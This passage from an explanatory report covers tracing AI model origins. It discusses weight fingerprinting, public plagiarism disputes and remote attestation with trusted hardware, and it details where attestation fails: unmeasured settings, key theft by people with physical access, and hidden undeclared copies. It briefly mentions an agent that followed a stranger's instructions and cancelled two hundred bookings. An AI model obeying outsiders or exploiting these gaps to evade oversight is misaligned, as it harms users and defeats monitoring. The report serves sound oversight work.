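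The test flags 950 of the 1,000 derivatives and 1% of the other 999,000 models, which is 9,990. Under 9% of the 10,940 flagged models are therefore derivatives. The share is this low, even though the test meets its stated error rates, because unrelated models outnumber derivatives by 999 to 1.

The false positive rate would have to be about one in a thousand for even half the flags to be right. A test set with 672 unrelated pairs is too small to establish a rate that low. A method that made no mistakes on 672 independent pairs could still, at 95% confidence, have a false positive rate as high as 0.45%, which would mean about 4,500 false flags in this library. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 56 models.

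A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both tests would flag about 900 derivatives and 100 other models, so 90% of the models flagged by both would be derivatives. But two tests that both rely on models' answers may well make mistakes on the same pairs of similar models. Combining a test of weights with a test of answers seems safer.

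A fingerprint match is much more convincing when other evidence already points to a particular model than when the match is the only reason for suspicion. If the odds were even beforehand, a positive result from the same test would make it about 99% likely that the suspected model was a derivative.

### A shortlist with a guarantee

Qiu and colleagues address the problem by testing a pool of candidate parents together instead of one at a time. This produces a shortlist of probable sources for the suspect model.

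1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts. The main experiments used 100,000 unfinished sentences.
2. Record how often each candidate's next word differs from the suspect's. (Another version compares meanings.)
3. Find the candidate that differs least, and test whether it stands out from the rest of the pool. To do this, shuffle the results among the candidates 1,000 times and count how often chance alone makes one stand out as much.
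4. If that happens in 5% of the shuffles or fewer, move the candidate to the shortlist and repeat with those left. Otherwise stop.

The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows without limit, the shortlist contains every true source with a probability of at least 95% (or another level the user chooses). The proof assumes that the prompts are independent and that the variation in scores meets some routine conditions.

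The proof also makes a much more important assumption: it defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest average difference from the suspect. If a model's parent is closer to it than its grandparent is, the proof covers only the parent, and the paper's own data show similarity fading with each generation. Some candidate will also always be closest, even when the real source isn't in the pool. In that case, the guarantee doesn't protect against wrongly naming that candidate as the source.

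The guarantee also covers missed sources, not false accusations. Under a second theorem, the shortlist contains exactly the true sources, but only if there is a clear gap between them and every other candidate. Models from the same family could easily be too similar to leave such a gap.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues used 455 models, most of them with fewer than 3 billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the shortlist included both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 models. The methods that test candidates one by one produced more false matches as the pool grew, much as expected from the million-model example.

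The paper also proposes a "Non-Infringement Score" for companies that want to show they did not infringe. It is the p-value from the first round, the share of shuffles that produced a result at least as strong as the real data did. A high score means only that no candidate stood out, which can also happen when there were too few prompts or the real parent was missing from the pool, so the score is not the probability that an accused company is innocent.

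### Two public accusations

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that a rival, Upstage, had built its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of weights that help keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable scale.

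Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but unrelated lists also score high when all their numbers are positive and close together. For example, two unrelated lists whose numbers average 1 and typically vary by 0.18 have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. LayerNorm weights often look like this, so a score of 96.8% could arise without any copying.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day at a public session. Digital Today reported that the company showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Kim also argued that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model. That percentage is weak evidence against copying, because a real sign of copying could survive in a very small part of a model. The logs and checkpoints are better evidence, since they can show a model developing from a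 random start.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, then re-examined its claim in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and accepted that a high LayerNorm similarity means little unless it is compared with the scores of other pairs of models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the two sides had resolved the matter within two days and that South Korea's science minister had thanked both chief executives.

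The accusation against Huawei had more evidence behind it. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper was *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the source of the older measure in the table above. The correlation was 0.927, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's code.

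Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and a different design from Qwen2.5-14B, so it can't be a simple fine-tune. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* argues that it could still derive from Qwen, citing a known case in which Alibaba's developers converted a small Qwen model to a similar design and the converted model kept much the same pattern of weights. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927 for similarity, which looked remarkable because most other pairs in the paper scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

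Huawei's research lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported the lab's explanation that the developers had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence about code rather than weights, but not the correlation. The Decoder reported that the analysis was later deleted from GitHub.

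Chen and colleagues' results show that a correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence for or against derivation. With their version of the measure, five of the 27 independent pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model at 0.956. Only 12 of the 27 fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Every real derivative scored at least 0.997, but none had a changed design, which might lower the score. Training records like those Upstage showed would be more useful.

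### Models trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may acquire many of the teacher's abilities and tendencies, but it receives none of the teacher's weights.

In Chen and colleagues' distillation test, Trace gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a score of 0.999 against Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The developers had started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights and trained the model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The fingerprint correctly identified the source of the student's weights, which was not the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If the developers had started with random weights, there would have been no parent's weights to find.

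Whether such a student counts as a derivative depends on the definition. Hu and colleagues count a model as derived only if somebody made it by modifying the base, so a student trained from random weights would be independent. It might still repeat the teacher's characteristic mistakes and match the teacher in a test like Stemma. That match would be a false positive for someone tracing copied weights, but it could be useful to someone tracing a dangerous flaw, because the student could have learned the flaw too.

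In September 2026, US officials accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. Weight fingerprints can't show whether this happened. The American companies' logs would probably be better evidence, because distilling a model takes a large number of its answers, which someone has to request through an account.

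Any definition that includes distillation also needs a cut-off, because the web now contains a lot of text written by AI. A developer who trains a model on web pages is training it partly on other models' outputs, even if unintentionally.

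## Remote attestation: proving which weights a machine has loaded

Fingerprints help when nobody will say where a model came from. Tolland, however, is willing to cooperate with the hospital that wants to buy its service. The hospital knows which file it wants (release 3) and which server will answer its requests, but it can't see which weights that server has loaded. Tolland could install a program that reports the hash of the weights, but because Tolland controls the machine, it could make the program report any hash. The hospital needs a report from a part of the machine that Tolland can't alter.

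A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects software while it runs and provides a signed report. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud firm rents out. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud firm's control software can read only scrambled data. Most customers buy this for privacy, but attribution depends on the signed report.

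### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes the procedure on AMD's processors.

1. AMD builds a different secret into each chip. A small security processor inside the chip derives a signing key from that secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, its built-in software.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes its initial memory one page, or small chunk, at a time. The final hash is the measurement.
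3. The hospital's checking software, called the verifier, picks a fresh random number (a nonce) and sends it to the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine hashes the nonce together with its own public encryption key. The security processor puts this hash and the measurement in a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate for that chip's key. An intermediate AMD certificate vouches for the chip's certificate, and AMD's root certificate, which the verifier already holds, vouches for the intermediate one.
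6. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The hashing in step 2 follows a simple rule, where ∥ means joining data end to end:

new value = hash(old value ∥ page ∥ details of the page)

Each value depends on all the earlier pages, so changing any page or the order of the pages changes the result. The measured memory holds the kernel (the core of the operating system), the first files it needs, and its command line (a short list of start-up settings).

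The nonce prevents Tolland from replaying an old report. Without it, Tolland could record a good report in March, change the software in April and keep sending the March report. The encryption key prevents Tolland from passing the hospital's challenge to a machine running the original software while answering the hospital's requests on another. The hospital encrypts its requests with the key in the report, and only the virtual machine that produced the report can decrypt them.

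The hospital still has to get the expected value from somewhere, and it can't tell from a hash alone what software the hash represents. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends letting every party inspect the source code. If the build is also fully reproducible, the hospital or a consultant can compile the code and check whether it gives the same measurement. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, similarly says that a software hash means little to a customer until it is tied to something like an audit.

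### Bringing GPUs into the report

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, so an attestation report covering only the main processor would leave out the chip that does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs handle attestation, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system from patents, talks and experiments on the H100.

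Each H100 has its own identity key fused into the chip. A verifier inside the protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU to NVIDIA. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the original, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests a signed report containing 64 measurements of components such as the GPU's firmware and settings. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of acceptable values for each version of the driver and firmware, and the check fails if any measurement doesn't match.

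The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on encryption keys, so anyone tapping the connection between them should see only scrambled data. Gu and colleagues treat this connection as untrusted.

All of this happens inside the server, where the hospital cannot observe it directly. The server can send both chips' evidence to an external service. Intel runs one that checks the report from an Intel processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed token covering both. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Alternatively, the virtual machine can check its own GPUs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a start-up program that collects the GPUs' reports and adds the outcome to the main report. The hospital can rely on that outcome because the start-up program is part of the measured software.

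When Gu and colleagues wrote in July 2025, NVIDIA had disabled this protection for groups of H100s working together, so models too large for one GPU couldn't use it. Tinfoil, a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, now lists support for several GPUs at once.

### Why the weights are missing, and how to add them

A server normally starts its operating system and serving software first, then reads the weights from disk. By then the measurement is complete. Two servers could therefore produce identical measurements while one ran release 3 and the other ran a cheaper model.

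Putting the weights in the initial memory image would fix this, but every model would then need its own image. Checking a signature after the download isn't enough, because the files on disk could change later. Tinfoil (2026) built a tool called Modelwrap to address both problems. The account below is the vendor's own description, although the code is open source.

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout.
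2. It computes a single hash, called the root, that covers the whole image.
3. The operator puts the root in the kernel's command line before the virtual machine starts. The chip measures the command line, so the signed report now covers the root.
4. Whenever the serving software reads part of the image, a component of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks that part against the root. If it doesn't match, the read fails.

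The report still describes only the start-up state, but that state now includes a commitment to particular weights and the code that blocks any others on that disk. The hospital also needs someone to read the serving software's code and establish that it can't load weights from somewhere else, such as the network. The checking component, dm-verity, is well tested, and Android phones have used it to protect their system files since 2013.

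### From 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes

The root comes from a Merkle tree, the same structure that Sigstore's log uses. Tinfoil's example is a 140 GB model split into blocks of 4 KB, or 4,096 bytes:

140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks

The software hashes each block to 32 bytes. A 4 KB block holds 128 hashes, so the first layer of the tree fills about 267,000 blocks. Hashing each layer in turn produces a second layer of 2,087 blocks, a third of 17, and a single block at the top. The hash of the top block is the root.

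Each layer is about 128 times smaller than the one below, so the tree takes up this fraction of the model's size:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

This agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured, and comes to about 1.1 GB for the example.

An ordinary hash of the whole file would also fit in 32 bytes, but the server would have to read all 140 GB before it could verify any part. With a hash tree, dm-verity can check one 4 KB block using only the four hash blocks on the path from that block to the root, so it can check each piece of the model as the server reads it, leaving no gap between the check and the use.

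Tinfoil found that the checks made loading take about 80% longer on a fast disk with nothing already in the computer's memory. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk and the model runs at full speed. Preparing the image is a one-off job that took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2. The loading delay would matter little for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it might matter for a service that constantly starts and stops copies.

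### Checking weights that nobody outside may see

If the model is public, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the server's report. The root hash covers a disk image rather than the original files, so it won't match any hash in the publisher's signed manifest. A careful customer would verify the signature first, then build an image from the verified files.

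Release 3 is private, so the hospital can't do this. Tolland can run Modelwrap on its own weights, though, and the hospital can record the root when the contract begins and compare it with the root in every later report. A matching root means the weights and configuration are the same, even though the hospital has never seen them. A different root could mean that Tolland switched to a cheaper model or just corrected a configuration file, so the hospital would have to ask Tolland which it was.

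The hospital can't identify the model from the root alone. Tolland could have loaded the wrong model on the first day and kept it there. An auditor with access to release 3 could settle this by computing that release's root once and publishing it, and the hospital could then do the daily comparisons without the auditor. An investigator could also compare roots. If servers in two countries report the same root, they are set up to load the same model, even if the developer has never shown it to anyone.

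### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

A developer can also make attestation a condition of running the model. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key management service. The developer can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.

1. The protected program starts on the operator's machine without the key and creates a temporary key pair.
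2. It sends the key service a signed report that includes the temporary public key.
3. The service checks the report against the developer's list of approved software.
4. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The operator supplies the machine but never holds the key, so it cannot use a copy of the file taken from disk. This lets a developer rent servers from a cloud firm, or install a model on a customer's premises, without handing over usable weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the developer checks the machine before releasing the key, and how the user checks it before sending any data.

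Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to log every use of the key service so that they can trace illicit decryption. Such a log could also be very useful for tracking running copies. Each machine has to request the key before it can load the weights, so the log would record when each copy started and what software its machine had, but not when the copy stopped. Refusing further requests wouldn't shut down a copy that had already decrypted the weights, though that copy would need the key again after a restart.

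The developer has three options for running the key service, which differ in security and difficulty. Using the cloud firm's own service is easiest, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could approve themselves by editing the list. If the developer runs the service on its own machine, it has to write secure software that interprets the reports correctly. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. The paper says this is effectively required for the two highest of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has set out for model weights. Running the service this way is also awkward to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

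The developer must also remove an old version of the protected program from the approved list if someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, an attacker could run that version, pass the check, and exploit the flaw once the weights are decrypted.

This arrangement also protects only the encrypted copies. Weights usually exist unencrypted when training finishes, and Tolland's contractor could have copied release 3 at that point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted version after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE.

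Companies have started work on a common format for the release conditions. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* says the format is intended for cases where a company wants to run a model beside its own sensitive records, while the model's provider wants only an approved application to be able to use the weights. The format is at an early stage. Its public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

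### Tying a test result to the model tested

The hospital may care more about whether release 3 passed a safety test than about whether it has changed. An ordinary test report names a model, and the hospital has to trust that the company tested the same weights it now serves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to connect the tested weights to the served ones. It also deals with mutual distrust between the developer, who wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor, who wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

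In the first of the design's three stages, which is optional, the developer loads the full model into a TEE, which compresses it and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions. In the second stage, the developer sends the encrypted weights to a new TEE, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score, and a public log stores the statement.

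In the last stage, which is the one the hospital would see, a TEE fetches the logged result and loads a model only if its hash matches. With each answer, the user receives a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test score. A user who keeps these records can later show a regulator what an audited model did. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that has to prove in court which model was driving at the time of an accident.

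Liu and Tsai found that almost nobody can rebuild a compressed model from its published details. The optional compression stage would also help with this problem. With a signed record from a TEE, an investigator who trusted the hardware and had checked the compression code could link the compressed file to its parent without rebuilding anything.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the TEE with the same number of ordinary processor cores and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

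| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches the figures for the ordinary processor without the TEE ($2.61 against $0.12). The TEE roughly doubles that cost, to about 48 times that of the GPU. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from using a processor without a GPU, since the TEE ran at 90% of the ordinary processor's speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built one.

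The compression stage is a weakness in the protocol, which lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one on the assumption that the first is a good approximation of the second. Their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the GPU version could also handle longer inputs. Their toxicity rates were closer, but the counts were 12 and 13 toxic replies on 500 prompts, far too few to show that compression had no effect on safety. A hospital should ask for a test of the version it will use.

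### Who offers these proofs, and who checks them

Several companies sold or ran attested AI services in 2026, mostly to protect customers' privacy. A service can prove that its software keeps prompts secret without proving which weights it has loaded, and only some of these services prove both.

Tinfoil's reports cover the weights through Modelwrap. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists what the service's reports measure: the firmware, the kernel, the serving workload and its policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The list doesn't include the weights. At launch, Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that Cohere planned to publish its serving software for auditors. Cohere's documentation now describes the code as open source and reproducible.

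Customers of Venice, another AI service, can also get a hardware report. Bednar (2026) audited it in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* and found that it left out both the serving software and the weights. Bednar still considers the report much better evidence than a promise not to keep logs, but it is little help to an investigator who wants to know which model produced an answer.

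Apple and Google work on a larger scale. Apple (2026) announced in June that it was extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, from its own data centres to Google's cloud. Converge Digest reported that Apple publishes the service's software for outside inspection. Google has its own service, Private AI Compute. But *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, argues that outsiders can hardly verify Google's service because the company has released neither the source code nor the finished program.

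Very few people check a report by hand. Apple's devices check reports automatically and send requests only to software that Apple has approved. Cohere's customers install a program that checks the service before sending any data. The program follows one of two patterns from *RFC 9334*, the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation. On AMD machines it uses the "background check" pattern: the program sends a nonce, examines the processor's report itself and asks NVIDIA about the GPU. On Intel machines it uses the "passport" pattern, in which the service shows a token that Intel issued after doing the checks. The tokens expire within minutes. A customer who uses the passport pattern has less to do but must trust Intel's checking service as well as its chips.

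These automatic checks are only as good as the program that runs them, and the company being checked often wrote that program. Outside scrutiny is growing. InfoQ (2026) reported that the certificate company DigiCert now provides independent attestation for Google's cloud in addition to Google's own checks. Andrew Miller's public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests providers' reports every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, only one of 22 entries passed every automated check that applied to it.

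The other 21 were not necessarily cheating, since some requests timed out and some models were no longer available. All six Tinfoil entries failed, yet Tinfoil earned the highest rating awarded in Miller's separate manual review. Miller also discloses that the registry uses software that reads Intel's and NVIDIA's tokens without checking their signatures, so even the passes call for some caution. The results mostly suggest that outsiders still find these reports hard to check.

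Checking can catch a substituted model, however. The registry's notes on NEAR AI, another provider, describe a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 on 5 May 2026 that went to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, with no warning to the user. A client program with stricter rules than usual caught the switch by comparing the name of the model served with the name requested. Checking a hash of the weights would also have caught it, even if the provider had kept the right name on the wrong model.

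## What remote attestation leaves unproved

If the report from Tolland's server passes every check, the hospital knows which software the machine started with and which weights that software should load. It doesn't know everything else that affects the answers, or anything about what Tolland runs elsewhere. Careful engineering can close some of these gaps, but others would remain even if every chip worked perfectly.

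### Settings outside the measurement

A measurement covers only what the system's designers chose to include. Most programs behave differently under different settings, so anyone who can alter an unmeasured setting can change what the system does without changing the attestation report.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's pre-launch audit of a Meta service that runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside TEEs so that Meta itself can't read the messages. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded settings after the measurement was complete. A malicious insider could have used those settings to make the server run extra code, and the attestation would still have passed.

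Meta now restricts what those settings may contain. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the issues fully and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all minor. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure everything a TEE loads and to treat anything unmeasured as hostile. Doing this thoroughly is hard because designers have to think of every input, and Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to have similar flaws. Gloria Z suggests that incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

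Tolland's server could have the same problem. If its serving software accepted an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, over the network after start-up, the report would still contain the correct root for release 3, but the hospital would get answers from a modified model. Also, if a server hashes the weights before compressing them, the hash identifies a model slightly different from the one the server runs.

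### After start-up

AMD's SEV-SNP takes its measurement once, when the virtual machine starts. If the hospital sends a new nonce a month later, it gets a newly signed report containing the same measurement. The new signature shows that the virtual machine is still running, but not whether an intruder has altered its operating system since it started.

Intel's TDX also has registers that software can update while it runs. They chain hashes as the start-up measurement does, so software can add to the record but can't erase anything. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that AMD has no equivalent. Arm has designed one, but they know of no chips on the market that include it. The registers are useful for recording normal changes, such as a new program that the operator installs, but less useful against an intruder who controls the operating system and can run a program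 without recording it.

Designers therefore try to limit what an intruder could use. Gloria Z describes systems that contain only the kernel, a start-up program and the serving software, with no remote login and no tool for installing anything else. If the measurement matches such a system, the hospital has better reason to believe that nothing has changed since it was taken.

A report can also become outdated even if the machine stays the same, when someone discovers a flaw in its software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in its October 2026 version, describes a clock that the host machine can't influence. The virtual machine uses it to enforce expiry dates and withdrawals, so a dishonest host can't keep an old version in service by turning the clock back.

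### Approved software that does harm

Attestation shows that a server is running the expected software, but not that the software behaves as it should. If the expected software secretly keeps a copy of every prompt, the server still passes. The server would also have passed attestation when Tolland's fourteenth agent followed a stranger's instructions and cancelled two hundred bookings, because it was running the right model and the right serving software.

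Outsiders therefore still need to review and rebuild the source code. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards allowing this, but that fully reproducible builds were still difficult. Meta enters its programs and model weights in a public log, currently run by Cloudflare. WhatsApp checks a server's measurements against the log before sending it any messages. Meta could still release harmful software, but it would have to do so in public, and an investigator could later see which versions it had approved.

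Reading the code doesn't reveal what the weights will do. Gloria Z is undecided about whether an auditor can judge a system whose weights stay secret. The weights are only numbers that the program multiplies, so an auditor could confirm without seeing them that the program never stores a prompt. But real serving software is complicated, and an auditor with a partial view might misjudge it. The argument for auditing without the weights seems fairly strong for privacy and much weaker for safety, because a model's harmful tendencies are mostly in its weights. For safety, the hospital would need test results tied to the hash of release 3, as in the audits that Schnabl and colleagues designed.

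Legal questions are even further from what a chip can measure. The attestation report would be the same whether or not Tolland broke the parent model's licence when it made release 3.

### The manufacturers' keys

Trust in a report ultimately depends on a certificate from a chipmaker, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. Customers can't inspect how chipmakers create and guard these keys.

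The manufacturers also make ordinary mistakes. In August 2026, Intel released firmware updates for TDX flaws it rated high severity (Intel 2026). A verifier has to track these updates and reject machines that haven't installed them. The WhatsApp design originally trusted the version number the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta now checks the version against AMD's signed certificate.

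One response is to publish the chip designs. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are working on open designs, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Outsiders can search a published design for mistakes or deliberate weaknesses, but they also need evidence that the factory built what the design shows. Gloria Z, who favours this approach, acknowledges that fabrication and supply chains are still opaque.

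The chips' keys need a separate solution. A physically unclonable function derives a chip's key from tiny, accidental manufacturing differences, so the manufacturer doesn't have to choose the key and load it onto the chip. Someone would still have to certify which keys belong to genuine chips.

A verifier can also require evidence from several parties that are unlikely to collude. Rezabek and colleagues combine the chipmaker's report with a second one that relies on the data centre's certificate, so someone who stole only the chipmaker's key couldn't forge both.

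### Operators with physical access

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could obtain its attestation keys, which also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation. An operator with such a key could sign a report that release 3 was running in a TEE while running a different model with no protection.

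The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for this reason. Intel kept its existing position in *TEE.fail* (2025). But the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to meet.

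The more useful view depends on who has physical access to the server. If Tolland rents from a large cloud firm, its staff can't reach the hardware, and the firm has little to gain from helping Tolland deceive a hospital. The chipmakers' exclusion then matters little to the hospital. If Tolland keeps the server in its own office, the party under suspicion has physical access, and Schneier's objection applies in full.

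Some vendors have since strengthened their hardware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different problem that requires physical access, although AMD still considers that problem out of scope. Meta acknowledges that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, encrypt neither their memory nor the fast links between GPUs. But VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA describes the protection as covering the whole rack.

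The server processors in the 2025 research already encrypted their memory, so more encryption would not necessarily prevent key theft. Chips that detect tampering would address the problem more directly. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reported in November that AMD had introduced chips with a protective sensor layer. The chips do not start if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. They are adaptable chips for customers in areas such as defence and finance, not the server processors that sign AMD's cloud attestation reports.

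### Finding out where the machine is

If physical security depends on the building, the hospital needs to know which building the server is in. *Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, a company that uses TEEs in cryptocurrency trading, points out that an ordinary report looks the same whether the machine is in a major data centre or a garage.

Intel has proposed a signed statement of ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for it. Flashbots describes the process.

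1. A cloud firm records the permanent identifier of every processor it buys.
2. Each server creates its own identity when it first starts, and Intel signs a document linking that identity to the server's processors.
3. The cloud firm signs an endorsement stating that the server with this identity belongs to it.
4. The server's attestation reports contain the identity, and the verifier looks for a matching endorsement.

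Google already offers a simpler check for its own cloud. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to take a chip's identifier from a report and look it up in a public registry, which gives the chip's zone and the date when Google last issued the chip's attestation certificates. Flashbots has added this check to its verification software.

In Rezabek and colleagues' design, a separate security chip also supervises the startup of the server's host software and signs a record of the software that was loaded. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of that chip's public key in its own report, so an operator can't easily combine a report from one machine with a record from another.

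| Method | What it adds to a report | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | The chip is in Google's cloud | Covers only Google | In use |
| Intel's endorsement | A named owner has claimed the machine | Depends on the owner's inventory | Draft |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The machine's location and its host software | Cloud firms must expose the security chip | Prototype |

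All three methods rely on the data centre's owner. Flashbots warns that a stolen server could keep its Intel endorsement until the endorsement expires or the owner revokes it. A dishonest owner could also hand a server to someone else without resetting its identity.

An attestation report that leaves out location can mislead a user even when nobody has touched the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a user could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's WhatsApp service and a product from Edgeless Systems. The encryption key in the hospital's report is also meant to tie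 the report to a connection, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems of which machine is answering.

### Other copies, and the people behind them

The most serious limit for tracking AI models is that a report can show that one copy is running but not that there are no others. Tolland could attest four servers and run release 3 on forty more that it doesn't attest. Better chips wouldn't change this, because a machine doesn't have to produce a report unless someone asks for one.

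Undeclared work can even run on the same machine as attested work. Gloria Z notes that the host's control software could start a second protected virtual machine that runs a different model without monitoring. TEEs isolate virtual machines from one another by design, so the attested one couldn't detect the second.

A small undeclared share can be enough to matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity:

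10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its "strict threshold" at 10²⁴ operations. The hidden 1% would reach it in under four months, even if every report from the rest of the data centre were accurate.

A key service's log comes closest to a full list of copies, but it misses any unencrypted copy that has escaped, and open-weight models have no such log. An inspector who wants to rule out undeclared copies has to account for all available computing power, which requires evidence from outside the TEEs.

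A report also identifies a chip rather than a person. Google partly addresses this by including a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number in the report. Google can connect the project to an account. An outsider can use the hash to confirm project details that somebody supplies, but can't learn the customer's name from it. The report also doesn't show which of Tolland's twenty agents sent a request or which client that agent was working for.

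### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

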